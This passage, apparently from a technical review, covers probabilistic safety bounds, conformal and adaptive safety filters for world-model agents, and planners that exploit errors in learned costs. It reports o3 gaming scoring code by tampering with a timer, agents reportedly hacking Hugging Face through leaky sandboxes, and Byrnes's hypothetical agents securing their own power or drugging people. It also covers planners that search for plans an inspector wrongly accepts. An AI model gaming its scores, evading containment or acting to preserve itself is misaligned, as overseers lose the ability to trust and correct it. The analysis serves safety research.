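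If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is (1−p)ⁿ. For p = 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. So an engineer who sees no failure in n runs can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For the simulated quadrotor that made 100 flights without a collision, the bound is about 3%, provided its starting positions were drawn independently from the situations it will meet. One failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n. To show with the same confidence that an agent fails at most once in a million runs, testers need about three million runs without a failure.

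The agent must stay the same throughout the test. An engineer who tries 100 versions on the same runs and keeps one that never failed may just have picked a lucky version. The bound then rises from ln(1/0.05)/n, the 3/n above, to ln(100/0.05)/n, or 7.6/n.

In *A probabilistic validation approach for penalty function design* (2020), Mammarella, Alamo and colleagues used a bound of this kind to choose the weight of a soft constraint. For each of 100 weights between 1 and a million, they simulated 2,614 runs of a small linear system with random disturbances and added up the constraint violations in each run. They then took the 60th-largest total for each weight. With 99.9999% confidence, at most 5% of new runs exceed that total, for all 100 weights at once. They chose a weight of 100, for which the total was about 0.05. The bound covers only the size of the violations, and 40% of the runs with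 this weight still broke a limit at some point.

### Testing a learned controller against a robust proof

Testing a network at random states can miss the states that matter, since the controller may steer the system into the few places where the network is wrong. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, avoided this problem by sampling whole trajectories. They trained a network to imitate an MPC controller for a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, and combined a proof with a count:

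1. They designed a robust MPC controller that provably keeps the reactor stable and within its limits even if every control input is off by up to η = 0.0051. Like tube MPC, it tightens its constraints to allow for these errors.
2. They trained the network on 1.6 million of this controller's decisions.
3. They simulated the reactor under the network's control from random starting states. At every step they also calculated the action that MPC would have chosen. A trajectory passed if the two actions never differed by more than η before the reactor reached the terminal set.

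The proof for the robust controller covers every trajectory that passes, whatever the network looks like inside. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower limit on the true share μ of passing trajectories, based on the share μ̃ in a sample of p:

```
μ ≥ μ̃ − √( ln(2/δ) / (2p) )        with confidence 1 − δ
```

Of 34,980 trajectories, 99.87% passed. For δ = 0.01, the square-root term in Hoeffding's inequality is 0.0087, so with 99% confidence, at least 99% of starting states lead to a stable trajectory within all limits. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound here, and an exact binomial calculation with the same counts gives at least 99.8%. The procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The finished network took 3 ms per decision, compared with 0.71 s for MPC.

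Later work has used parts of this method. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) uses robust MPC and a neural network to control a real KUKA arm, but leaves statistical guarantees for such experiments to future research. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) applies Hoeffding's inequality to a more direct test of whether each simulated trajectory is stable and meets its constraints. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) reviews similar methods, including two that control the water level in a tank.

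In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with MPC for a power tool that tightens bolts with up to 40 hammer blows a second. The tool needs a decision every millisecond, but MPC took 116 ms on average, even on a desktop processor. Their network took 0.24 ms. It stayed within 2% of the MPC output throughout 97.99% of 35,000 simulated trajectories, which gives a lower bound of 97.1%, at 99% confidence, on the probability of staying within that limit for a whole trajectory.

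Passing this test is weaker evidence of safety for the wrench than for the reactor. The wrench's MPC has soft state limits and doesn't tighten them to allow for network errors, so no proof connects an error below 2% with safety. The simulations also used a partly learned model of the wrench. On the real tool, the spring angle at impact settled at about 0.16 rad instead of the intended 0.2, probably because the model doesn't quite match the hardware. The 97.1% figure doesn't account for this mismatch.

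### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets its margin by ranking past errors. Suppose a car has predicted its stopping distance in 99 earlier stops, and an engineer has recorded how far short each prediction fell. The engineer takes the 90th smallest error as the margin. If the next stop is statistically like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin. For n past errors and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up.

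The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the past and new errors wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but it fails when the first stop on a wet road follows 99 on dry roads. The 90% is also an average over all kinds of stops. If a tenth of stops are on ice, the margin may cover all the stops on other surfaces and none of the icy ones.

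The steps of a single run are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before and one skid can make many predictions in a row wrong. Researchers can instead give each whole trajectory a single score and assume only that the trajectories are exchangeable.

This remedy fails if the agent behaves differently after calibration. Suppose the 99 stops come from a driver who brakes gently, so the margin is only 1 m. A planner that uses this margin brakes later and harder, so the tyres slip more and the errors grow larger than they were in the calibration stops. A safety filter causes the same problem when it makes recovery manoeuvres that never occurred in the calibration runs.

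As with *JEPA-Shield*, the guarantee covers only one new trajectory, not all the plans a planner compares. If each of 300 candidate plans has a 5% chance of an error beyond the margin, an average of 15 will have one, and the planner may well pick one of those.

### Adjusting the margin during operation

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the exchangeability assumption. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), needs to observe the true value after each prediction. It then adjusts the miss rate that it uses to set the next margin:

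```
α(t+1) = α(t) + λ·(α − err(t))
```

Here α is the target miss rate, λ is the step size, and err(t) is 1 if the error at step t exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The margin at each step is large enough to cover a share 1−α(t) of the past errors. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Starting from 0.1, three misses in a row take α(t) below zero. The margin then becomes infinite, so no miss can happen until hits have raised α(t) enough to make the margin finite again.

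Because of this, α(t) always stays between −λ and 1+λ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

```
share of misses − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (λT)
```

so the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α(1), 1−α(1)) + λ)/(λT). If α(1) also starts at 0.1, this finite-time term is 0.95/(0.05·T) = 19/T. After 200 steps it is 0.095, which permits 39 misses where the target was 20. For runs of up to 21 steps, the bound permits a miss at every step.

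The term is this large mainly because it also covers the harmless case of too few misses. For too many misses, the same equation limits the term to (α+λ)/(λT), which is 3/T here, so 200 steps can contain at most 23 misses.

The proof requires no assumptions about where the errors come from. In Gibbs and Candès's predictions of share price volatility, a fixed margin failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive margin kept its coverage close to 90%.

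But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream of data, so misses can cluster. The update rule limits this only loosely. In the worst case, α(t) can climb to 1 after a long period without misses, and 23 misses in a row are then possible before the margin becomes infinite. At 20 m/s and ten decisions a second, the car travels 46 m during those misses, more than its 40 m stopping distance.

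### Calibrated safety filters for world models

LatentSafe, the original latent safety filter, trains a safety value function V on futures generated by a world model. It lets the task policy act while V at the predicted next state is above a fixed threshold, and otherwise switches to a learned safe policy. If the world model is wrong, V can be wrong too. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose world model was trained without any examples of the car entering one of two danger zones. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that zone, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image.

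The UNISafe filter trains an ensemble, a group of networks that all predict the next latent state, and measures how much their predictions disagree. It treats strong disagreement as a failure, so V is low near unfamiliar situations as well as near known hazards. Conformal prediction with one score per trajectory sets the threshold for strong disagreement. The guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations but not how often the filter misses dangerous, unfamiliar ones, because the calibration data contain only familiar situations.

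In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with LatentSafe and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe left 8% of trials unfinished, compared with 1% for LatentSafe. In a simpler car task, the calibrated threshold gave a balanced accuracy of 94% in telling safe states from unsafe ones, compared with 71% for a threshold 0.3 higher and 90% for one 0.3 lower.

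Huriot and colleagues apply ACI to the safety value instead. Their filter, ACoFi, predicts the safety value of an action and recalculates it one step later from the state the agent reached. The score is how much the prediction overestimated this value. ACI uses past scores to set a margin that raises the threshold the task policy has to pass.

In a simulated driving task with obstacles, ACoFi with α = 0.1 had 20 unsafe steps per 1,000, compared with 140 for a fixed threshold and 287 with no filter. The car reached 0.8 goals per run with ACoFi, 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 5.92 with no filter. A step counted as unsafe when the learned V was negative, so the unsafe-step figures don't measure collisions.

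### Searching for the worst case within the observed error

A value function trained on a wrong world model can be consistent with its own predictions and still be wrong about the world. Cao and Bansal, in *When World Models Lie*, therefore measure the error of the world model directly. At each step, they compare the latent state ẑ(t) that the world model predicted with the state z(t) that the encoder computes from the new observation:

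```
e(t) = ‖z(t) − ẑ(t)‖₂
```

ACI turns past errors into a radius q. The filter then searches a ball of this radius around the next predicted state for the lowest safety value:

```
V̄ = min V(z)   over all z with ‖z − ẑ(t+1)‖₂ ≤ min( q(t+1), q_max )
```

The task policy acts if V̄ is above the threshold; otherwise, the safe policy takes over. Suppose V is 6 at the predicted state and falls by 1 per unit of distance in one direction. With a radius of 2, V̄ is 4 and the task policy continues. If the world model's errors grow and the radius increases to 7, V̄ is −1 and the safe policy takes over.

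The cap q_max keeps the search from reaching latent states that don't correspond to anything real. To set it, Cao and Bansal find an error threshold for each calibration trajectory such that at most a fraction α_traj of its steps exceed the threshold. They then choose q_max so that, with probability at least 1−α_cal, the threshold for a new trajectory is no greater than q_max. The radius equals q_max at the start of a run, when the filter has no errors to learn from.

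Their theorem limits how often the prediction error leaves the ball. With probability at least 1−α_cal,

```
share of steps with e(t) > radius  ≤  α + α_traj + (max(α, 1−α) + λ)/(λT)
```

The proof starts from the fact that an error outside the ball must exceed q(t) or q_max. By the ACI result, the share of steps with an error above q(t) is at most α plus the finite-time term. If the new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, the share of steps with an error above q_max is at most α_traj, with probability at least 1−α_cal. Adding these two limits gives the bound.

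The bound is loose with the settings Cao and Bansal used. For their simulated arm, α was 0.2, α_traj 0.1, α_cal 0.05 and λ 0.05. Over 200 steps, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the error leaves the ball in at most 38.5% of steps. For the real arm, they raised both α_traj and α_cal to 0.25, which weakens the guarantee to at most 53.5% of steps with 75% probability.

### From prediction errors to robot failures

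Even a much tighter bound would not limit how often the robot fails. Three trained components lie between prediction error and safety, and the theorem certifies none of them:

- **The value function.** V learned from the same world model whose errors the filter is meant to catch. It can be high throughout the ball in a situation where the safe policy can't prevent a failure.
- **The failure classifier.** If the classifier labels a toppled vase as safe, V has no reason to be low near one.
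- **The encoder.** If the encoder can't detect a glass vase, the vase is missing from both z(t) and ẑ(t), and the error stays small.

The search for the lowest V uses gradient descent, which may also miss the true minimum. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. The ball widens only after an error has occurred, which may be too late if the first large error comes just before a collision. They also note that the filter's recovery actions can break exchangeability if the calibration runs include no such actions.

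### Tests on a slippery patch and a robot arm

Cao and Bansal first tested the filters on a simulated car that must steer around an obstacle. They trained its world model on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery patch where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. With their filter the car steered away in time, but with the other filters it collided.

| Filter | Warning signal | What its guarantee limits | Signal on the slippery patch |
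|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | None | Nothing | None |
| UNISafe | Disagreement in an ensemble | False alarms on familiar trajectories | Stayed below the threshold until the collision |
| ACoFi | Over-optimism of the learned safety value | Steps where the learned value falls below its predicted lower bound | Stayed at zero for several steps |
| Cao and Bansal | Distance between predicted and observed latent states | Steps where this distance exceeds the radius | Rose sharply |

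Ensemble disagreement failed as a warning because networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in the type of world model that Dreamer uses. They had models predict 50 steps ahead in four simulated tasks, then ran the same actions in the simulator. The error in the predicted body positions grew over those steps, but the disagreement did not. When predictions began in unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in predictions from familiar states. The researchers suggest that predicted states drift towards regions well covered by the training data. Disagreement can therefore flag a single unfamiliar step but is unreliable over a long prediction. Observed error avoids both problems, but the robot can measure it only after acting.

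In the next test, a simulated Franka Panda arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Its world model learned from 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other filters'. Cao and Bansal then made the world model less accurate by changing the length of its time step or delaying its observations by up to four steps. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying states as unfamiliar and the arm stalled.

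Cao and Bansal compared a new filter with LatentSafe, ACoFi and UNISafe on a real Franka Panda that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In each of three conditions, they replayed 20 recorded action sequences that had failed and 20 that had succeeded with each filter, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the throws that would otherwise have failed. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When observations were ten steps old, a delay of two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws as the new one. The search for the worst case raised the computing time per step from about 18 ms to 40 ms, within the 67 ms available.

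These results are encouraging for the use of observed error as a warning signal, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if a filter rescued all 20 throws in one condition, its true failure rate there could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

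## Arguments and experiments on planners that exploit errors in their cost

A planner compares many plans and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost. If the learned cost or the world model contains errors, this search favours plans whose predicted cost is low only because of an error. Researchers disagree about how serious this is for agents with fixed guardrail objectives. LeCun treats the safety of such agents as an engineering problem that good design can solve. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that nobody yet knows how to write a cost that would make a highly capable agent safe.

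### LeCun's claim of safety by design

LeCun contrasts his planning agents with large language models, which companies make safer partly by fine-tuning, or further training on examples of good answers. LeCun (2024) wants future systems to be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and he repeated the phrase in a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that fine-tuning covers common questions but always leaves many rarer ones, on which a model may produce nonsense. A planning agent instead predicts what each action would do in its current situation. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that acting without this ability might be dangerous.

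LeCun described the guardrails more fully in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton called for AI with something like maternal instincts. According to the news outlet Crest Africa, LeCun wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He considers submission to humans and empathy essential, and added simpler guardrails such as "don't run people over". AMI Labs, which he later founded, also promises planning subject to safety guardrails, and lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses. Neither statement includes a formula for empathy or submission.

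In October 2026, LeCun discussed several recent incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents. He also said the agents did exactly what people had asked. But a planner with a flawed cost function also does exactly what that function specifies, so his remark doesn't show whether the containment or the objective was at fault. The incidents are also weak evidence about LeCun's own design, because they involved existing agents rather than planners with guardrail objectives.

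Later that month, LeCun spoke in Seoul. *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (金融界, 2026) reports him saying that objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before carrying out an action. He conceded that this is not simple, but called it a problem that engineering can solve. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said at the same event that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also expects AI to improve gradually, which rules out the sudden arrival of a system able to dominate humanity.

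### Byrnes's criticism

Byrnes agrees that an agent built to LeCun's 2022 plan could be controllable and kind, but only if someone works out what the intrinsic cost should contain. LeCun suggests that human company and praise could lower the cost and human pain could raise it, but he gives no code for either. Byrnes argues that no known intrinsic cost gives strong reason to expect an agent that is both highly competent and motivated by human welfare.

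Some of the proposed drives could work against human control. Suppose a low battery raises the intrinsic cost, and the world model predicts that people may not recharge the robot. Plans to secure its own power supply then have a lower predicted cost than plans to wait. Pain and curiosity raise similar problems. Removing all three drives wouldn't be enough, because most goals are easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on and controls more resources. People have these drives too and are often kind, but they also have social motives, which nobody yet knows how to write as a cost.

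Byrnes sketches how an engineer might build part of the intrinsic cost from human ratings. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict a weighted sum of the ratings, and the engineer freezes it inside the intrinsic cost. This prevents the network from drifting later but also preserves its mistakes.

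This design has two generalisation problems. The trained scorer has to rate scenes unlike any in the labelled videos, and the critic has to predict future ratings for plans unlike anything in the agent's past. The agent's search makes both problems adversarial because it looks for low predicted costs, even when they result from errors in the scorer or critic. In one of Byrnes's examples, films of happy people get good ratings, and certain odd textures in the film make the ratings even better. The lowest-cost plan may then be to make such films and play them on a loop. In another example, the agent keeps people permanently on a morphine drip, and they keep thanking it.

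These are thought experiments, and Byrnes doesn't predict that an agent would do these particular things. They show that a hardwired social drive doesn't guarantee social behaviour. This undermines the claim that such agents are safe by design, but it doesn't show how often real agents would fail.

### Replies to the criticism

In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost reads latent variables instead of raw video, so a scorer that receives something like "a person is smiling" might ignore odd textures. Byrnes accepts that this could make the scorer's problem less severe, but the critic's problem remains and labelling becomes harder, because people can't read 300,000 numbers the way they can judge a video. The correct rating also depends on which facts the latent state represents, since a person may be in good physical health but deeply distressed. Further training of the encoder could also change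 what the frozen scorer measures, as with the temperature term.

Guardrails can also be much simpler than empathy. If sensors reliably measured the distance to every person, engineers could write "don't run people over" as a hard constraint and use the proofs for known models. With a trained detector, the planner's search can again exploit errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidate routes would hit someone, these routes are the shortest, and the detector wrongly passes each of them with probability 1%. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that at least one dangerous route passes, in which case the planner chooses a dangerous route. Errors on similar routes are usually correlated, which lowers this figure, but the detector's accuracy on single routes still overstates the planner's safety.

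LeCun's design also has the advantage of making plans explicit, so a person or a program can inspect the predicted states before the agent acts. Inspection works for harms that the world model predicts and the inspector can recognise. But if the planner responds to each rejection by submitting the plan with the next-lowest cost, it ends up searching for a plan that the inspector wrongly accepts. A human inspector can avoid this by stopping the agent after a suspicious plan instead of asking for another one.

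LeCun's comparison with jets relies on iteration. Engineers built unreliable machines, studied their failures and improved them. Byrnes objects that fixing one exploited error leaves the others in place, since nobody has a general method for making networks robust to inputs chosen to cause errors. He also worries that researchers may learn to build very capable planners before they learn to write the intrinsic cost, in which case iteration would begin with agents whose failures may be irreversible. LeCun's argument is the stronger one for a warehouse robot, whose failures are visible and limited, but past improvement provides much less reassurance about an agent that could conceal a failure or prevent people from correcting it. The disagreement depends largely on whether serious failures will appear early enough for people to correct them.

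### How selection turns small errors into large ones

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that all have a true cost of 50. The learned cost of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The errors cancel out over all the plans, but the planner chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. The chance that all n errors lie above −x standard deviations is

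```
Φ(x)ⁿ
```

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. For n = 1,000 this chance is one half at x = 3.2, and the lowest error is on average 3.24 standard deviations below zero. The chosen plan therefore appears to cost about 37, although it costs 50 like all the others.

| Plans compared | Average underestimate for the chosen plan, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
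| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions. The effect requires neither biased estimates nor hostile intent. Similar plans often share an error, which weakens the effect because an error common to all plans doesn't change their order. With 1,000 plans and a correlation of 0.9 between each pair of errors, the average underestimate of the chosen plan's cost falls from 3.24 to 1.02 standard deviations.

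With errors of this kind, a planner underestimates the cost of the plan it chooses but still does better on average than choosing at random. Suppose the true costs also vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 4. The chosen plan appears to cost 32 and really costs 41 on average, so half of the apparent saving is real. In general, the real share is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true costs and σ is that of the errors.

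Rare, large errors are much worse. Suppose the learned cost is exact for 999 of every 1,000 plans, and the costs of those plans are spread evenly between 40 and 60. The remaining plan leads to a collision and has a true cost of 500, but the network assigns it 0. The average error over all plans is only 0.5.

| Random plans compared | Chance of choosing a collision | Average true cost of the chosen plan |
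|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.5 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 46.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 84 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 331 |

A little search helps because it finds ordinary plans with lower cost. The average true cost is lowest when the planner compares about six plans. Beyond that, the added collision risk outweighs the benefit of finding better ordinary plans. A planner that samples hundreds of action sequences in each of many rounds would almost always find the error.

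Planners that follow the gradient of the cost can find errors even more efficiently. A plan with 15 time steps for an arm with seven joints has 105 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by one unit changes the error by the same small amount w. Changing them all by one unit in random directions then produces an error of around √105·w, or about 10w. A gradient planner can change every number in the direction that lowers the predicted cost, which produces an error of 105w.

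The 2ε bound limits the damage however much the planner searches, but only if ε is at least as large as the largest error in the learned cost. Hard constraints on a correctly measured state also limit the damage, because the planner can then choose a slow or wasteful plan but not one that violates the constraints.

### Experiments with learned world models and critics

Wang and colleagues distinguish two uses of a world model. An agent can search the model at every decision, or use it only to train a policy. The policy may then retain the model's errors after training. Researchers have observed exploitation in both cases.

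In an early experiment, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a policy inside a learned model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs and scores one point for each time step survived. At first, the policy learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing at all. With little randomness in the model's predictions, the policy scored 2,086 points in the model, close to the maximum of 2,100, but only 193 in the real game, where a policy that moved at random scored 210. More randomness made the model harder to exploit. At the best setting, the policy scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the game. With slightly more randomness, its score in the game fell to 753.

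Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, studied a planner that searches at decision time. In one test, on a simulated industrial process, the optimised plans looked good in the learned model but didn't work as predicted in the simulator. They then trained a network to remove noise from the training trajectories and used it to penalise plans that differed from them. The penalty improved both sampling-based and gradient-based planning. Because it measures how familiar a plan is rather than its cost, it also discourages good plans that the agent has never tried.

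A planner can exploit an error in its critic even if the world model is accurate. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found persistent overestimation of value in TD-MPC2-style agents. The planner generates the training data, but the critic evaluates actions from a separate learned policy. These actions may be missing from the data, so nothing corrects the critic when it rates them too highly. Keeping the policy closer to the planner's recorded actions greatly improved performance over TD-MPC2 on simulated humanoids with 61 degrees of freedom. The experiments measured task reward, so they show that overestimation harms performance but not how often it causes accidents.

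Comparing a system's predicted score with its real score, as Ha and Schmidhuber did, gives the most direct evidence of exploitation. A low real score alone could also mean that the task is too hard. But a policy that scores nearly the maximum in the model and worse than chance in the game has learned behavior that works only in the model.

World models also face deliberate attacks, in which someone manipulates their training data, observations or other inputs.

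### Experiments with language models

The most detailed measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers optimise the language model's answers for a high predicted reward. The reward model corresponds to a planner's learned cost with the sign reversed, but this setup usually has no model of the physical world.

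In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because constantly asking people is expensive. The gold model labelled the training data for smaller proxy reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score. One method, best-of-n, generates n answers with the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as a sampling planner picks a plan.

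As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and often fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

```
gold score = d·(α − β·d),      where d = √KL  and  KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n
```

The KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, with a gold score of 1.25. With 60,000 answers, the score would fall to 1.16. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation.

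The experiment was idealised because the gold model was itself a network, and its labels had none of the inconsistencies of human judgement. But this setup made it easy to measure the true objective at every stage, which is rarely possible with people or robots. The curve has the same general shape as in the earlier collision example, with a gain from moderate search and a loss from too much, although the loss here is far smaller.

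Optimisers also exploit scores that are not learned. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, a language model working as an agent, got a high score in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks by exploiting the scoring code or the task's set-up instead of solving the problem. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it tampered with the timer. On another set of mostly software tasks, it exploited the scoring or set-up in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. One likely reason is that agents could see the scoring function in the research tasks.

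These results bear on LeCun's proposal because his intrinsic cost is also fixed. Freezing the cost function prevents an agent from rewriting it, but the agent can still find unintended ways to score well. The results don't show how often a robot with LeCun's architecture would do this. A language model can write code that alters its own test, whereas a planner that can only move an arm has far fewer ways to interfere with its cost.

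### Pessimism and uncertainty penalties

A pessimistic agent adds a penalty for uncertainty to its predicted cost:

```
pessimistic cost = predicted cost + λ·uncertainty
```

Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted cost of 52 and an uncertainty of 1, while an unfamiliar plan has a predicted cost of 40 and an uncertainty of 10. An ordinary planner chooses the unfamiliar plan. With λ = 2, the pessimistic costs are 54 and 60, so a pessimistic planner chooses the familiar plan.

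Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *MOPO* to learn from recorded data alone. They trained several world models and reduced each predicted reward in proportion to the models' uncertainty. In one test, the data came from a simulated four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30°. MOPO scored about 2,500 points, slightly more than the best recorded run. MBPO, the method it builds on, has no such penalty and scored about 14. MOPO trains a policy in the world model and doesn't plan at decision time, but a planner can use the same kind of penalty, as Li and Lee's reactor controller does. Li and Lee compared their controller only with one that had no terminal cost, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

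The right penalty weight λ is hard to choose in advance. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) adds the penalty to the predicted safety cost and adjusts its weight during training. The weight rises when the real safety cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is well below it. In simulated tasks, this method led to fewer violations than earlier safe learning methods. The adjustment relies on observed safety costs, so it can respond to a minor violation but doesn't help if the first violation is fatal.

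Pessimism has also reduced over-optimisation in language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and scored each answer by the lowest of their ratings, among other conservative rules. With best-of-n selection, these rules almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because all the reward models in an ensemble sometimes made the same mistake.

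The world models that Berger and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. A planner exploits this weakness by searching for plans with low predicted cost and low estimated uncertainty. In the earlier collision example, suppose the uncertainty penalty excludes 90% of the plans with a hidden collision. With 1,000 random plans, the chance that the planner chooses one with a collision falls from 63% to 9.5%, but with 10,000 plans it is 63% again. A penalty that misses a fixed share of errors therefore lets the planner search more plans before the problem returns, but doesn't remove the problem.

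Pessimism can also prevent learning. In his interview with Manyika, LeCun suggests that a curious agent should predict how reliable its predictions are. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, he says, the agent should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. A pessimistic planner would avoid the same action. Byrnes sees promise in penalties for unfamiliar plans but expects the obvious versions to cripple an agent's ability to learn and do research. An engineer can allow uncertain actions only where hard constraints limit the harm, such as letting a robot drop an unfamiliar toy but not an unfamiliar chemical. Here too, the constraints must not depend on the uncertain predictions.

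### Adversarial training and limits on search

Instead of penalising errors, researchers can look for them and retrain the world model. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, tried this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. A world model learns to predict the next state from recorded actions, but a gradient planner then uses it to invent new actions, which may lead it far from the recordings. They tested two remedies:

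- One runs the planner's action sequences in the simulator and adds the true outcomes to the training data.
- The other makes small changes to recorded states and actions, chosen to increase the model's prediction error, and trains the model on the changed examples.

With the improved training, gradient planning matched or outperformed the cross-entropy method on simulated navigation and object manipulation tasks, in a tenth of the time. This is direct evidence from planning agents that training against a planner's likely errors can help. But the experiments measured task success, not safety. The first remedy also needs a simulator or real trials of possibly bad plans, and the second covers only small changes around recorded data.

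Developers can also make the planner search less. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, caps the size of actions, which keeps its planner near familiar movements. For language models, developers often penalise the KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, this penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping optimisation early. The best stopping point depends on the proxy's errors, which developers usually don't know.

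Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n selection for language models can perform poorly when n is large because it exploits errors in the reward model, even if it works well for a suitable n. Their method combines pessimism with a different selection rule, sampling answers with a probability that rises with the predicted reward but stays limited relative to the original model. They proved that its performance doesn't deteriorate as the number of samples grows.

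Taylor (2016) had proposed a simpler rule of this type in *Quantilizers*. The agent draws plans from a base distribution that people consider reasonably safe, ranks them by predicted cost and picks one at random from the fraction q with the lowest predicted cost. Any bad plan is then at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. In the collision example, where one random plan in 1,000 hides a collision, choosing from the lowest 10% gives a collision chance of at most 1%, however many plans the agent compares. The average true cost is about 45.6, compared with 331 when the agent picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost out of 1,000.

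The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If half the plans in that distribution are dangerous, the rule does not make the agent safer. The guarantee also applies to each decision separately, so the risk adds up over a run.

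## Experiments with learned safety costs and safety filters

Most of the experiments on over-optimisation measured how well agents performed their tasks. Other experiments measured how often agents broke safety limits after learning what to avoid from a cost signal or labelled images. The two main approaches tested are training the agent to keep a learned safety cost low and adding a learned filter that overrides unsafe actions.

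### A benchmark with a true cost signal

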